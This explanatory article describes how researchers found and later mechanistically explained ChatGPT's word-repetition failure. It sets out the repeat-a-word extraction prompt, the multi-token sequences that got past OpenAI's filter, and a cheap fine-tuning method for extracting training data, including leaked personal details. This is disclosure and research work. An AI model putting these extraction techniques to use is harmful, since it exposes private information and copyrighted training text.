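# Finding failures in large language models by testing and explaining them by mechanism

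## What counts as a failure mode and what counts as explaining one

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that write by continuing text. Programmers don't specify how a model should answer each question. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits an enormous body of text. Nothing labels what each number does, so misbehaviour is hard to explain. People found most known failures by trying an input and looking at the output, and any explanation came later. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal numbers do, offers another approach, which is to find the part of the model responsible for a failure and, ideally, predict the failure before any user encounters it. Whether this is possible depends partly on what counts as a failure and what counts as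 an explanation, and defining either requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces all of the model's output. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

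Most leading models use the transformer design. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens to an information highway. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

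$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The additions matter for everything that interpretability researchers do. The final state is the sum of the starting vector and whatever each component contributed, so a researcher can take one contribution away and see what the rest produce. (The subtraction is not perfectly clean, since later components also react to the gap.)

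Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it may look at, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula:

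$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Language models also apply a mask that prevents each position from drawing on later tokens. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights always sum to one, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no available token is useful. Researchers call a token that receives far more attention than its meaning warrants, normally the first token, an attention sink.

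Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. They compute $\sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The neurons are the units in the middle of this computation, and each one measures how well the residual stream matches a particular pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the match. The size of the match is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activations" for all the numbers a model computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed after training. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. The usual hypothesis is that this happens because of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by spreading each feature over many neurons and using few features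 at a time (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into the probabilities.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the algorithm goes through billions to trillions of tokens of text, and at each position it adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. The resulting base model continues text in whatever style the text suggests, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. Alignment training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good answers, and often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. The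 aligned model has a steady chat persona and declines some requests, but it is the same network with adjusted weights and may still contain what pretraining stored in it.

### Failures, vulnerabilities and exploits

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a model behaves against its developer's intent. It must be repeatable because random token sampling can produce a strange answer that never recurs. Because the definition depends on intent, the same output can be a failure in one setting and ordinary in another. A base model that continues abusive text with more abuse is doing what it was pretrained to do, but an aligned assistant that does the same has failed. Intent also explains why reciting a stranger's phone number is a failure while reciting a software licence on request is not.

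Black-box testing means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. It works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and it requires no theory of what happens inside them. In 2023, researchers using this method asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it output passages of its training data.

Those researchers borrowed a distinction from computer security to describe what they had found. A vulnerability is the underlying flaw, and an exploit is one input or method that takes advantage of it. They used SQL injection as a comparison. Some websites build database commands by inserting whatever the user types directly into the command. If a user enters a "username" that contains an instruction to delete the table of users, the database may carry it out. The malicious username is the exploit, and the way the website builds commands is the vulnerability. A firewall that rejects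 any input containing the words "drop table" blocks that username, but differently worded attacks can still exploit the flaw. Fixing it requires rewriting the program so that the database never treats user text as a command.

In the ChatGPT case, the exploit was asking the model to repeat a word endlessly. According to the researchers, the vulnerability was that the model had memorised training text and was prone to divergence, in which a model told to repeat a word stops and produces other text. Filtering out repetitive prompts does not fix either problem.

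Memorisation here means storing training text in a way that lets the model reproduce it. The criterion must be strict because any fluent writer of English will reproduce short phrases by accident. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, count only verbatim runs of at least 50 tokens. They chose this threshold by comparing the largest public training sets with news articles published later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. They also discard strings with little variety, such as long stretches of blank space. They do not count near-copies, so their criterion tends to undercount memorisation.

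Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorisation. Let $\text{Gen}(p)$ be the text a model produces from a prompt $p$. A training passage $x$ is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\text{Gen}(p) = x$. To test for *discoverable* memorisation, the tester splits a training passage into an opening $p$ and a continuation $x$, and checks whether $\text{Gen}(p) = x$. Suppose a company's privacy notice was in the training data. The notice is discoverable if a tester who holds that data enters the first half and the model returns the second. It is extractable if an outsider can devise a prompt that makes the model produce it. Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable memorisation as an upper bound on what a model has stored, and extractable memorisation as what an attacker could get. Only someone with the training set can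 measure discoverable memorisation, and even an attacker who extracts a passage needs some reference text to confirm that it was memorised.

### A rule, a training cause, a mechanism

People who ask why a model failed may want quite different answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an English-to-Spanish system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English leaves the doctor's sex open, Spanish grammar forces a choice, and the masculine is a good translation. But if the system also makes every nurse of unstated sex a woman, and the developer doesn't want it to guess anyone's sex from their job, the pattern is a failure mode even though no single output is wrong.

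One answer is a behavioural rule that states which inputs trigger the failure. For example, when the English doesn't specify a person's sex, the model translates doctors as male and nurses as female. A tester can find this rule without examining the model's internals, by changing one word of the input at a time, such as swapping "doctor" for "teacher" or adding "she". The developer can then avoid the failure without changing the model, for instance by detecting such sentences and showing the user both translations. But the rule may not hold for jobs nobody tested, and it doesn't explain why the failure happens.

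A training cause is the data or the objective that produced the behaviour. Perhaps the example translations contained far more male doctors than female ones, or perhaps training scored each output against a single human translation, so that guessing the more common sex improved the score. Researchers can check a suspicion about data directly by removing the suspect examples, training again and comparing the two models. Retraining a large model takes so much computation that they often estimate the result mathematically instead. A developer who knows the cause can change the data or the scoring and retrain.

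A mechanistic explanation is an account of which components in the model produce a behaviour, tested by changing those components. For example, a neuron might activate on "doctor" and raise the probability of "el" through its contribution to the residual stream. A developer who knows this can repair the existing model by switching the neuron off or editing its weights.

Separate research communities attribute model behaviour to input features, training data and internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these communities mostly use the same techniques: changing one of these factors and observing the output, computing how sensitive the output is to it, or fitting a simple linear model to the relation. The three kinds of explanation still cannot replace one another.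 Someone who knows that the dataset is full of male doctors still has to find which neuron to switch off, and finding it would not show which documents shaped it. The difference also matters for security, because a behavioural rule is enough to block an exploit but closing the vulnerability normally takes retraining or repair.

### Two tests of an explanation

Any of these accounts can sound right but still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues urge researchers to treat a description of a component's role as a hypothesis until they have validated it, and complain that the field has often confused hypotheses with validated descriptions.

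One test is whether intervening on the named cause changes the behaviour. Let $F$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of "el" at the start of the doctor sentence, and let $o$ be the activation of the suspect component. The researcher forces $o$ to some other value $\tilde{o}$, leaves the input and the weights alone, and computes

$$\Delta F = F(\text{with } o \text{ set to } \tilde{o}) - F(\text{unchanged})$$

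A large $\Delta F$ is evidence that the component matters. The same logic applies to a behavioural rule, tested by changing the trigger in the input, and to a training cause, tested by changing the data. However, if the neuron helps to produce every masculine article in Spanish, switching it off will remove the biased "el" along with all the legitimate ones, so researchers also have to check what else changed. Forcing a component to an unnatural value can also push the model into a state it would never reach on its own. A small $\Delta F$ does not rule the component out, since another component may be doing the same job.

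The other test is whether the explanation predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Lee and colleagues use "prediction" in the scientific sense of a claim about what should happen under stated conditions, rather than the usual machine learning sense of a model's output. In their translation example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron active on those sentences might detect doctors or men, and only a doctor neuron would be evidence that the system guesses sex from profession. Switching the neuron off could remove the masculine form in either case, so intervention alone can't show which it detects. Only new sentences can distinguish the two. "The doctor is a woman" should activate a doctor neuron but not a man neuron, while "The man lost his keys" should do the reverse.

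Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. A less demanding measure is counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict how the model would behave on an altered input. People can also predict behaviour without knowing its causes. Anyone who has read enough of the translator's output could guess that "surgeon" will come out masculine. Anyone who wants to repair a failure needs the intervention test, and anyone who hopes to foresee one needs the prediction test, run on inputs unlike those that suggested the explanation.

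### The main tools

Several tools change something inside the model and so can serve directly as intervention tests.

- Ablation switches off an internal component, usually by replacing its output with zero or an average, to see what changes.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the behaviour moves with it.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs, to push the output in a particular direction.
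- Circuit discovery searches for a small set of connected components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour.

Other tools read activations without altering the model. Their output is a hypothesis, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use.

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a given property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations.
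- The logit lens applies the model's last step, the conversion into vocabulary scores, to an earlier layer, to show which tokens that layer already favours.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separately labelled features, only a few of which are active at a time.
- A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features to imitate what a part of the model computes, so that researchers can trace the computation through them.
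- An activation oracle, the tool that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) develop in *Activation Oracles*, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity.
- A natural language autoencoder, the subject of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

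## How outside testing found that ChatGPT leaked training data

Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found the ChatGPT leak by accident, without any of these tools, on 11 July 2023 while working on attacks for an unrelated paper. He noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved very oddly if the prompt contained something like "and then say poem poem poem". His team did not understand what they had found until 31 July, when they compared the odd output with the Pile, a public collection of text that they had used in earlier research. Long passages appeared in both, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data. The team sent a draft paper to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on 30 August, waited the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a fix, and published on 28 November.

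Other people had already seen output like this without realising what it was. In April 2023, staff at the file-storage company Dropbox found during a security review that repeated characters in a prompt could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and write irrelevant text. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, recall that Dropbox took this text for hallucination, meaning plausible material that a model has made up. In May, a Reddit user told ChatGPT to reply with nothing but the letter A. After a long row of As, it switched to what looked like a French bulldog breeder's sales page, including a one-year health guarantee. BGR's *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT’s computer brain* (2023) described this as a malfunction. The writer tried several letters, got nothing unusual, and wondered whether OpenAI had already fixed the problem. Several more researchers independently found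 the exploit in early August, and according to Nasr and colleagues, they also didn't realise that the model was regenerating training data.

Nobody could tell just by reading the puppy advertisement that it was copied, even though that looks obvious in hindsight. A language model can invent a convincing sales page as easily as it can reproduce one. Nasr's team had spent several years extracting training data from models, so they had reason to suspect copying and a dataset to check the text against.

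### Telling a copy from an invention

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers could not look the passages up in it. In 2021 some of them had extracted text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and confirmed about 600 passages by searching for them on Google. That method was far too slow for the amount of text they now had. They built a substitute for the secret data by merging the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, four public datasets that other groups had assembled for training language models. After they removed duplicate documents, the corpus was nine terabytes. ChatGPT had presumably learned from much of the same web text, so the researchers counted any 50 consecutive tokens of its output as memorised if they also appeared in the corpus.

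The researchers used a suffix array to check every output against nine terabytes of text quickly. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists all the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Any string that occurs in the text begins some suffix, so a program can look for "nan" by going to the middle of the list, working out which half "nan" would fall in, and repeating the step on that half. Each comparison halves what is left, so searching a single list of nine trillion positions would take only about 43 comparisons. The real array took up 45 terabytes, too much for one machine's memory, so the researchers split it into 32 pieces and loaded them one after another. Building it and running every search for the paper took three weeks on one large computer.

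A match in the corpus is strong evidence of memorisation, but ChatGPT may have learned an unmatched passage from a page that the corpus lacks, so the absence of a match is only weak evidence against it. To see how much they were missing, Nasr and colleagues took 494 outputs, cut them into 50-token pieces and searched Google for each piece by hand. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, but only 70 in their corpus. Part of the gap may exist because the hand check also accepted passages that were nearly word for word. The automatic method still probably missed about half of the copied text, so the paper's counts are best read as minimums. With a random 200 gigabytes of the nine-terabyte corpus, they would have found slightly under 20% of the memorised text that they found with all of it.

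In a modest outside check for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, a reporter also looked up passages the researchers had published and found them on live web pages, including news articles, fan wikis and a casino wholesaler's site.

An attacker with no corpus would need some other way to pick out the genuine passages. Nasr and colleagues tried scoring each output $x$ by the ratio

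$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{model}}(x)}{\text{entropy}_{\text{zlib}}(x)}$$

The numerator measures how poorly the model predicts the passage it wrote, and the denominator measures how much information is left after zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, compresses the passage. A low ratio means that the model predicts the text much better than its wording alone would justify, which is a sign of memorisation. The paper describes the method as highly precise, but reports a precision only a little above 30% when judged by web search. Since 150 of 494 is also 30%, those figures don't clearly show that the score did better than choosing outputs at random. The finding that ChatGPT leaked training data doesn't depend on this score, but an attacker without reference text would partly depend on it to use the leak.

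### What the attack produced

The researchers attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI sold to developers through its programming interface (API). Their prompt asked the model to repeat a word forever, followed by the word 50 times. The model typically repeated the word several hundred more times before producing other text. Most of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction of the responses included passages copied from its training data.

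The researchers extracted over 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, gives a count of 27,171 for the same sum. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to more than 4,000 characters. Others included the whole of Poe's *The Raven*, the abstract of a *Nature* article, fragments of JavaScript and a bitcoin address. The address is especially good evidence of memorisation because the model could hardly have produced such a random string by chance. Over 93% of the passages came up only once, so more queries would almost certainly have extracted new ones, and a rough extrapolation in the 2023 paper put the total near a gigabyte.

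Some of the text was personal. One response to "poem" ended in the email signature of a real company founder, including a mobile number. To measure how common this was, the researchers checked 15,000 outputs, using search patterns for details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and a language model for less regular cases. They then looked up each candidate in the corpus. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output seemed to contain personal information, the information was genuine 85.8% of the time. It included names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses, and the researchers describe the people affected as "dozens of individuals". The 2025 version uses a narrower measure and reports that 9.5% of divergent outputs contained a phone number or an email address. That figure comes from pattern matching alone, so the two percentages measure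 different things.

To judge how unusual the leak was, the researchers compared it with the standard attack on a base model, which gives the model five random tokens from Wikipedia and lets it continue. They adapted this for ChatGPT by asking it to write out the five tokens and carry on. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02% fell inside a 50-token match with the corpus. Word repetition raised the rate about 150 times, to roughly 3%. The researchers also ran the standard attack on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, and got 0.85%. ChatGPT looked about 40 times safer than this model under the standard attack, but word repetition made it leak about three times as much as the standard attack had extracted from the instruct model.

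Asking the model to repeat "company" drew out 164 times as much training data as asking it to repeat "know". Words differed in how often they made the model diverge, and in how likely it was to produce memorised text once it had. Only single-token words worked. When the researchers used a word that the model's vocabulary splits into two or more tokens, the model either kept repeating it or replied that doing so "would not be productive".

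They measured this contrast on the instruct model because OpenAI's API gave token probabilities for it but not for the chat model. After a single-token word had appeared about 250 times, the probability that the model would repeat it again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. They found this unusually sharp threshold from the model's outputs alone, which don't show what happens inside the network at that point.

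### Why standard tests would not have revealed it

OpenAI has not published how it tested gpt-3.5-turbo before release. Its public description of the later GPT-4 has a section on privacy, so Nasr and colleagues suspect that the company had also checked gpt-3.5-turbo for leaks. They then showed how a careful check could have found almost none.

The natural test, for discoverable memorisation, normally requires the training data. The word-repetition attack had recovered some of that data, so the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of them exactly and came within five tokens on another 4%. The instruct model, given the same openings, completed 75% exactly and 84% to within five words. An auditor who ran this test on the chat model alone would have missed more than nine in ten of these passages,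 even though the attack had already shown that the model contained them.

Alignment training and the chat format probably each account for some of the difference. A chat system wraps each message in a template and makes the model begin its reply after a marker for the assistant's turn, so a user can't get it to continue a text directly, as one can with a base model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a memorised sentence about the number of BBC staff, it apologised and replied that they had not given complete information. The experiment does not separate the effects of training and format, and the 2025 version lists both as possible reasons.

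The chat model and its instruct sibling could reproduce the same passages, even though OpenAI had probably trained them differently after pretraining. The memorisation therefore most likely came from the pretraining they shared, which would mean that alignment training had left the stored text in place and only made it harder to reach. The 75% figure doesn't measure how much of its training data the instruct model had memorised, because it applies to long passages that the chat model had already released, and these may be among the easiest to recall.

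The researchers concluded that developers should test the base model as well as the aligned model and the finished product. Outsiders could not test ChatGPT's base model because OpenAI had not released it. The researchers acknowledge that their advice has a limit, because a base model that writes hate speech is weak evidence about an assistant trained not to write it. The inference is stronger for memorisation, because the experiment gives direct evidence that the stored text survived the alignment training.

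### What the researchers could and could not explain

Nasr and colleagues offered one hypothesis for why ChatGPT had stored so much text and another for why repeating a word released it. They presented both as speculation.

The researchers suggested that ChatGPT had stored the text because OpenAI trained it for many epochs, or passes through the same data. A company that serves millions of people saves money by running a smaller model, and extra training can make up for some of the lost quality. Because good text is limited, extra training means repeating the same documents. To test the link between epochs and leakage, the researchers ran their standard attack on models that another group had trained for different numbers of epochs on parts of a public dataset. They could extract a larger share of the training data from models trained on it for more epochs. This makes the hypothesis plausible,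 but the researchers did not know how many epochs OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only why the model had stored the text, not why the model released it.

To explain the leak, the researchers looked at how developers prepare pretraining text. To save computation, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them. A model learns that the text before a marker is irrelevant to the text after it, so when it reaches a marker, it acts as if it were starting a new document. OpenAI's API stops users from entering the marker, but the researchers suspected that repeating one token many times has a similar effect. The model would disregard the conversation and begin a new document, which would sometimes be one it had memorised.

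The researchers tested the hypothesis on LLaMA 7B, a Meta model whose weights are available to researchers. They gave it one token many times over and examined the queries in its last attention layer. As the token repeated, the query at each position rapidly came to resemble the query for LLaMA's beginning-of-text marker. This did not happen with ordinary text. The resemblance fits the hypothesis, but LLaMA 7B differs from ChatGPT in an important way, because it did not release training data when repetition made it diverge. The researchers also measured only the similarity and did not change the queries to see whether the divergence would stop, so the finding has not passed the intervention test.

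Some of the researchers' own observations don't fit the hypothesis well. If repetition fully reset the model, the repeated word should not affect what comes next. Yet prompts containing "book" or "poem" produced passages from novels and whole poems, and obscene words made explicit material more likely, so at least some trace of the prompt evidently survived. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a two-token word should fail to produce the same reset, and the researchers wrote that they "do not have an explanation for why this is true".

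The 2025 version keeps the hypothesis about epochs but omits the one about the marker. It leaves the cause of divergence to future work, and other researchers have since used circuit analysis to study that cause.

### Blocking the exploit

By the time the news broke, ChatGPT was already refusing requests to repeat a word, including one from a 404 Media reporter who tried the prompt with "poem". Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* quotes a warning that such a request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", although OpenAI's terms did not explicitly prohibit it. OpenAI also added a filter to its API to reject any prompt that repeated a single token enough times.

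The researchers held that this blocked the exploit but left the vulnerability open, perhaps to attacks that look nothing like word repetition.

Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox report that in January 2024 the filter still let through prompts that repeated certain sequences of more than one token, and that these could make both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. OpenAI had built the filter around single tokens. Earlier tests had found that only single tokens worked, but those tests asked the chat model to repeat ordinary words, and the finding did not hold for the other sequences that Dropbox put directly into its prompts. Dropbox's evidence of memorisation is weaker than that in the original study. In its GPT-3.5 example, the output followed a software manual closely, but the longest of the four matching stretches was 43 tokens, below the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. The GPT-4 example was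 a passage from Genesis that was very close to a published translation but not identical. OpenAI, however, confirmed both as training-data leaks. Dropbox reported them on 24 January and by 29 January found that the filter also covered longer sequences.

The 2025 version of the study adds evidence that divergence is common among language models. All 12 open models tested diverged when told to repeat a word, though they almost never went on to recite training data. OPT 1.3B diverged 32% of the time, and Pythia 1.4B, a model of nearly the same size, 85%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released after the original paper, diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were memorised text, from 23 documents. gpt-3.5-turbo differed from these models in that its divergence led to memorised text more often.

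Nasr and colleagues also showed that an attacker could extract the stored text without repetition. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model further on their own examples, and supplied 1,000 passages they had already extracted. In each example, the first few tokens served as the prompt and the whole passage as the desired answer, so the training encouraged the model to continue text like a base model. They then prompted the tuned copy with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. About 17% of the tokens it produced were inside 50-token matches with the corpus, not counting anything in the tuning examples. The tuning cost $3. The method also worked on GPT-4, where their word-repetition attack had failed.

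The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2, an open model from Meta that is available in both base and chat versions. In the largest size, 4.11% of the base model's output was memorised text, while the chat version produced none. Fine-tuning the chat version on the extracted passages raised its rate to 1.44%. In a further test with longer prompts, a fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens for over 75% of memorised passages that the researchers had held back from the tuning. In the original study, the untuned chat model had done so for 3.5% in a similar test.

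## How circuit analysis explained the repetition failure, and what it left unexplained

By the end of 2023 it was clear that ChatGPT's flaw was not limited to one prompt, but nobody knew why a model would write "poem" several hundred times and then write something else. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave the first mechanistic explanation in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They had no access to ChatGPT's internals, so they studied small open models, mainly the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. They found a circuit that identifies the first token of a text and turns it into an attention sink. A long run of one token triggers the same circuit.

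### What attention sinks are for

Sinks are nearly universal in transformer language models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. On ordinary text, 92% of the heads in LLaMA-2 7B and 99% of those in LLaMA-3 8B met that standard. Sinks depend little on the text's meaning, since the LLaMA-2 figure was still 90% on random tokens. They also depend little on alignment training, since LLaMA-2's base and chat versions scored almost the same.

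The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when there is nothing relevant for the head to attend to. A head that finds the subjects of verbs, for example, has no relevant target at most positions. The surplus attention goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it and its unusually small value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes heads in Llama and OLMo models that are active on some kinds of text and attend mostly to the sink on others. Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax by training models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights did not have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared.

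Some researchers think the sink does more than hold spare attention. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, review a theory that sinks stop a deep model from blending its tokens until they become indistinguishable. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that the sink carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. The sink has a useful function in all these views, and earlier research had linked it to fluent output, so a developer can't assume that deleting it from a finished model is harmless.

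### How the model finds its first token

To build a sink on the first token, the model has to identify which token is first. This is difficult in LLaMA-2 because its position encoding, RoPE, adds nothing to a token's own vector to mark it as first. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, which lets a head use the distance between two tokens.

According to Yona and colleagues, the first attention layer identifies the first token using the mask that hides later tokens. In this layer's heads, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so its score with itself is low and it attends mostly to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so all its attention weight falls on itself, however low the score, and the head returns its value vector unmixed, whereas later tokens receive a blend of value vectors. Strictly, then, the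 layer detects a token that is alone, which in normal text is always the first one.

Blending leaves a trace that later components can pick up. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model it by supposing that all value vectors have length 1 and that any two of them have an average dot product of $\alpha^2$. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

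$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the squared length are both 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1, and with $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ the squared length drops to 0.55 because the parts that the vectors don't share partly cancel out. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 about sixty tokens later.

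Feed-forward neurons then turn this small difference into an enormous one. In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues found a neuron in the first layer that perfectly separates first tokens from the rest, and two neurons in the second layer, out of about 11,000, that respond by adding very large values to the first token's state. They call these two "sink neurons". Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the large values in the same model to the same feed-forward block, and worked out why the block amplifies so strongly. For the few entries of the state vector that blow up, its output is roughly

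$$\text{output} \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the incoming state, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Doubling the match with $s$ quadruples the output, so a token that matches well gets a huge boost and one that matches weakly gets almost none. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, more than 98% of them triggered the effect in all seven models they tried.

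Each attention block first rescales every state to a standard size, so size alone doesn't explain why a large state attracts attention. The rescaling preserves direction, and a state with a few very large entries points in almost the same direction whichever token it came from. It therefore always yields nearly the same key, and training can align other tokens' queries with that key. Measurements by Gu and colleagues in LLaMA-3 8B fit this explanation. The first token's key is shorter than other keys, but it scores highly because it lies at a small angle to other tokens' queries.

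### Why a run of one word looks like a beginning

If the text is "poem poem poem" and so on, every copy of "poem" has the same value vector in the first attention layer, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. Only the prefix, the text before the run, such as the user's instruction, changes the result, and its share of the attention shrinks as the run gets longer. A "poem" deep in the run therefore gets almost the same output as it would alone.

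Let the prefix have $k$ tokens, let the word have occurred $n$ times, and let $w$ be the total attention that the last copy gives to the prefix. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the prefix's value vectors, weighted by attention, and $v$ is the value vector of the repeated token, then

$$\text{output} = w\,\bar{p} + (1-w)\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{output} - v = w\,(\bar{p} - v)$$

The output differs from that of a lone token only in proportion to $w$. If all tokens get equal attention scores, $w = k/(k+n)$. A 10-token instruction then gets about 17% of the attention after 50 repeats and 1% after 1,000.

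Real heads don't score all tokens equally. If each prefix token scores 3 points higher than each copy of the word, the softmax weights it about 20 times as heavily ($e^3 \approx 20$), and the prefix still holds about 17% after 1,000 repeats. But a higher score only delays the decline, because a model's scores are bounded and enough repeats will still push the prefix's share toward zero.

Yona and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Informally, as the number of repeats grows without bound, the state of the last copy approaches the state that the same token would have if it were the entire text. After one layer the difference is at most

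$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. Each further layer can magnify the remaining difference only by a limited factor, so the result holds for a model of any depth, although a deep model may need many more repeats. The proof covers any position encoding that acts only on queries and keys and stays within bounds, which includes RoPE.

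Repeating "poem" tended to bring out poems, which didn't fit the reset hypothesis of Nasr and colleagues. The theorem helps explain this. Under the theorem, the model ends up in the state it would have if a text had just opened with the word "poem", rather than a blank one.

It also suggests why they found that two-token words didn't work. Repeating such a word alternates between two value vectors, so the average never settles on either one. An experiment by Kiya and colleagues supports this explanation. They fed models 64 copies of one token and found the extreme values at every position in Llama 3.2 3B. When they replaced one of the first three copies with a different token, the extreme values disappeared from the positions after it. If one different token can have this effect, it makes sense that a run needs hundreds of copies to overcome a whole instruction.

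The theorem describes a smooth decline, so it doesn't explain why Nasr and colleagues saw OpenAI's instruct model stop repeating at a sharp threshold. The squaring in the feed-forward block could turn a gradual change into an abrupt one, but this is a guess, and OpenAI's model may not contain such a block.

### Evidence that the circuit is responsible

Yona and colleagues first checked that repeated tokens resemble first tokens inside the model. In LLaMA-2's middle layers, copies of "the" drew about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence does. With more repeats, the size of the repeated token's state in the second layer rose until it was close to that of the beginning-of-text marker. They also compared the first attention layer's output for a single word with its output for the same word after a prefix and up to 500 repeats. The difference shrank as the repeats increased,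 as the theorem requires.

The evidence above is correlational. Setting the sink neuron's output to zero while the model read 1,200 repeats of each token in "Another one bites the dust" sharply shrank the states of both the repeated tokens and the genuine first token, so the same neuron enlarges both. Ablation had a similar effect in three other models, which differ in how much repetition they need before a sink forms.

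| Model | Repeats needed | Layer with the sink neurons | Number of sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | third | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | second | 2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | second | 2 |

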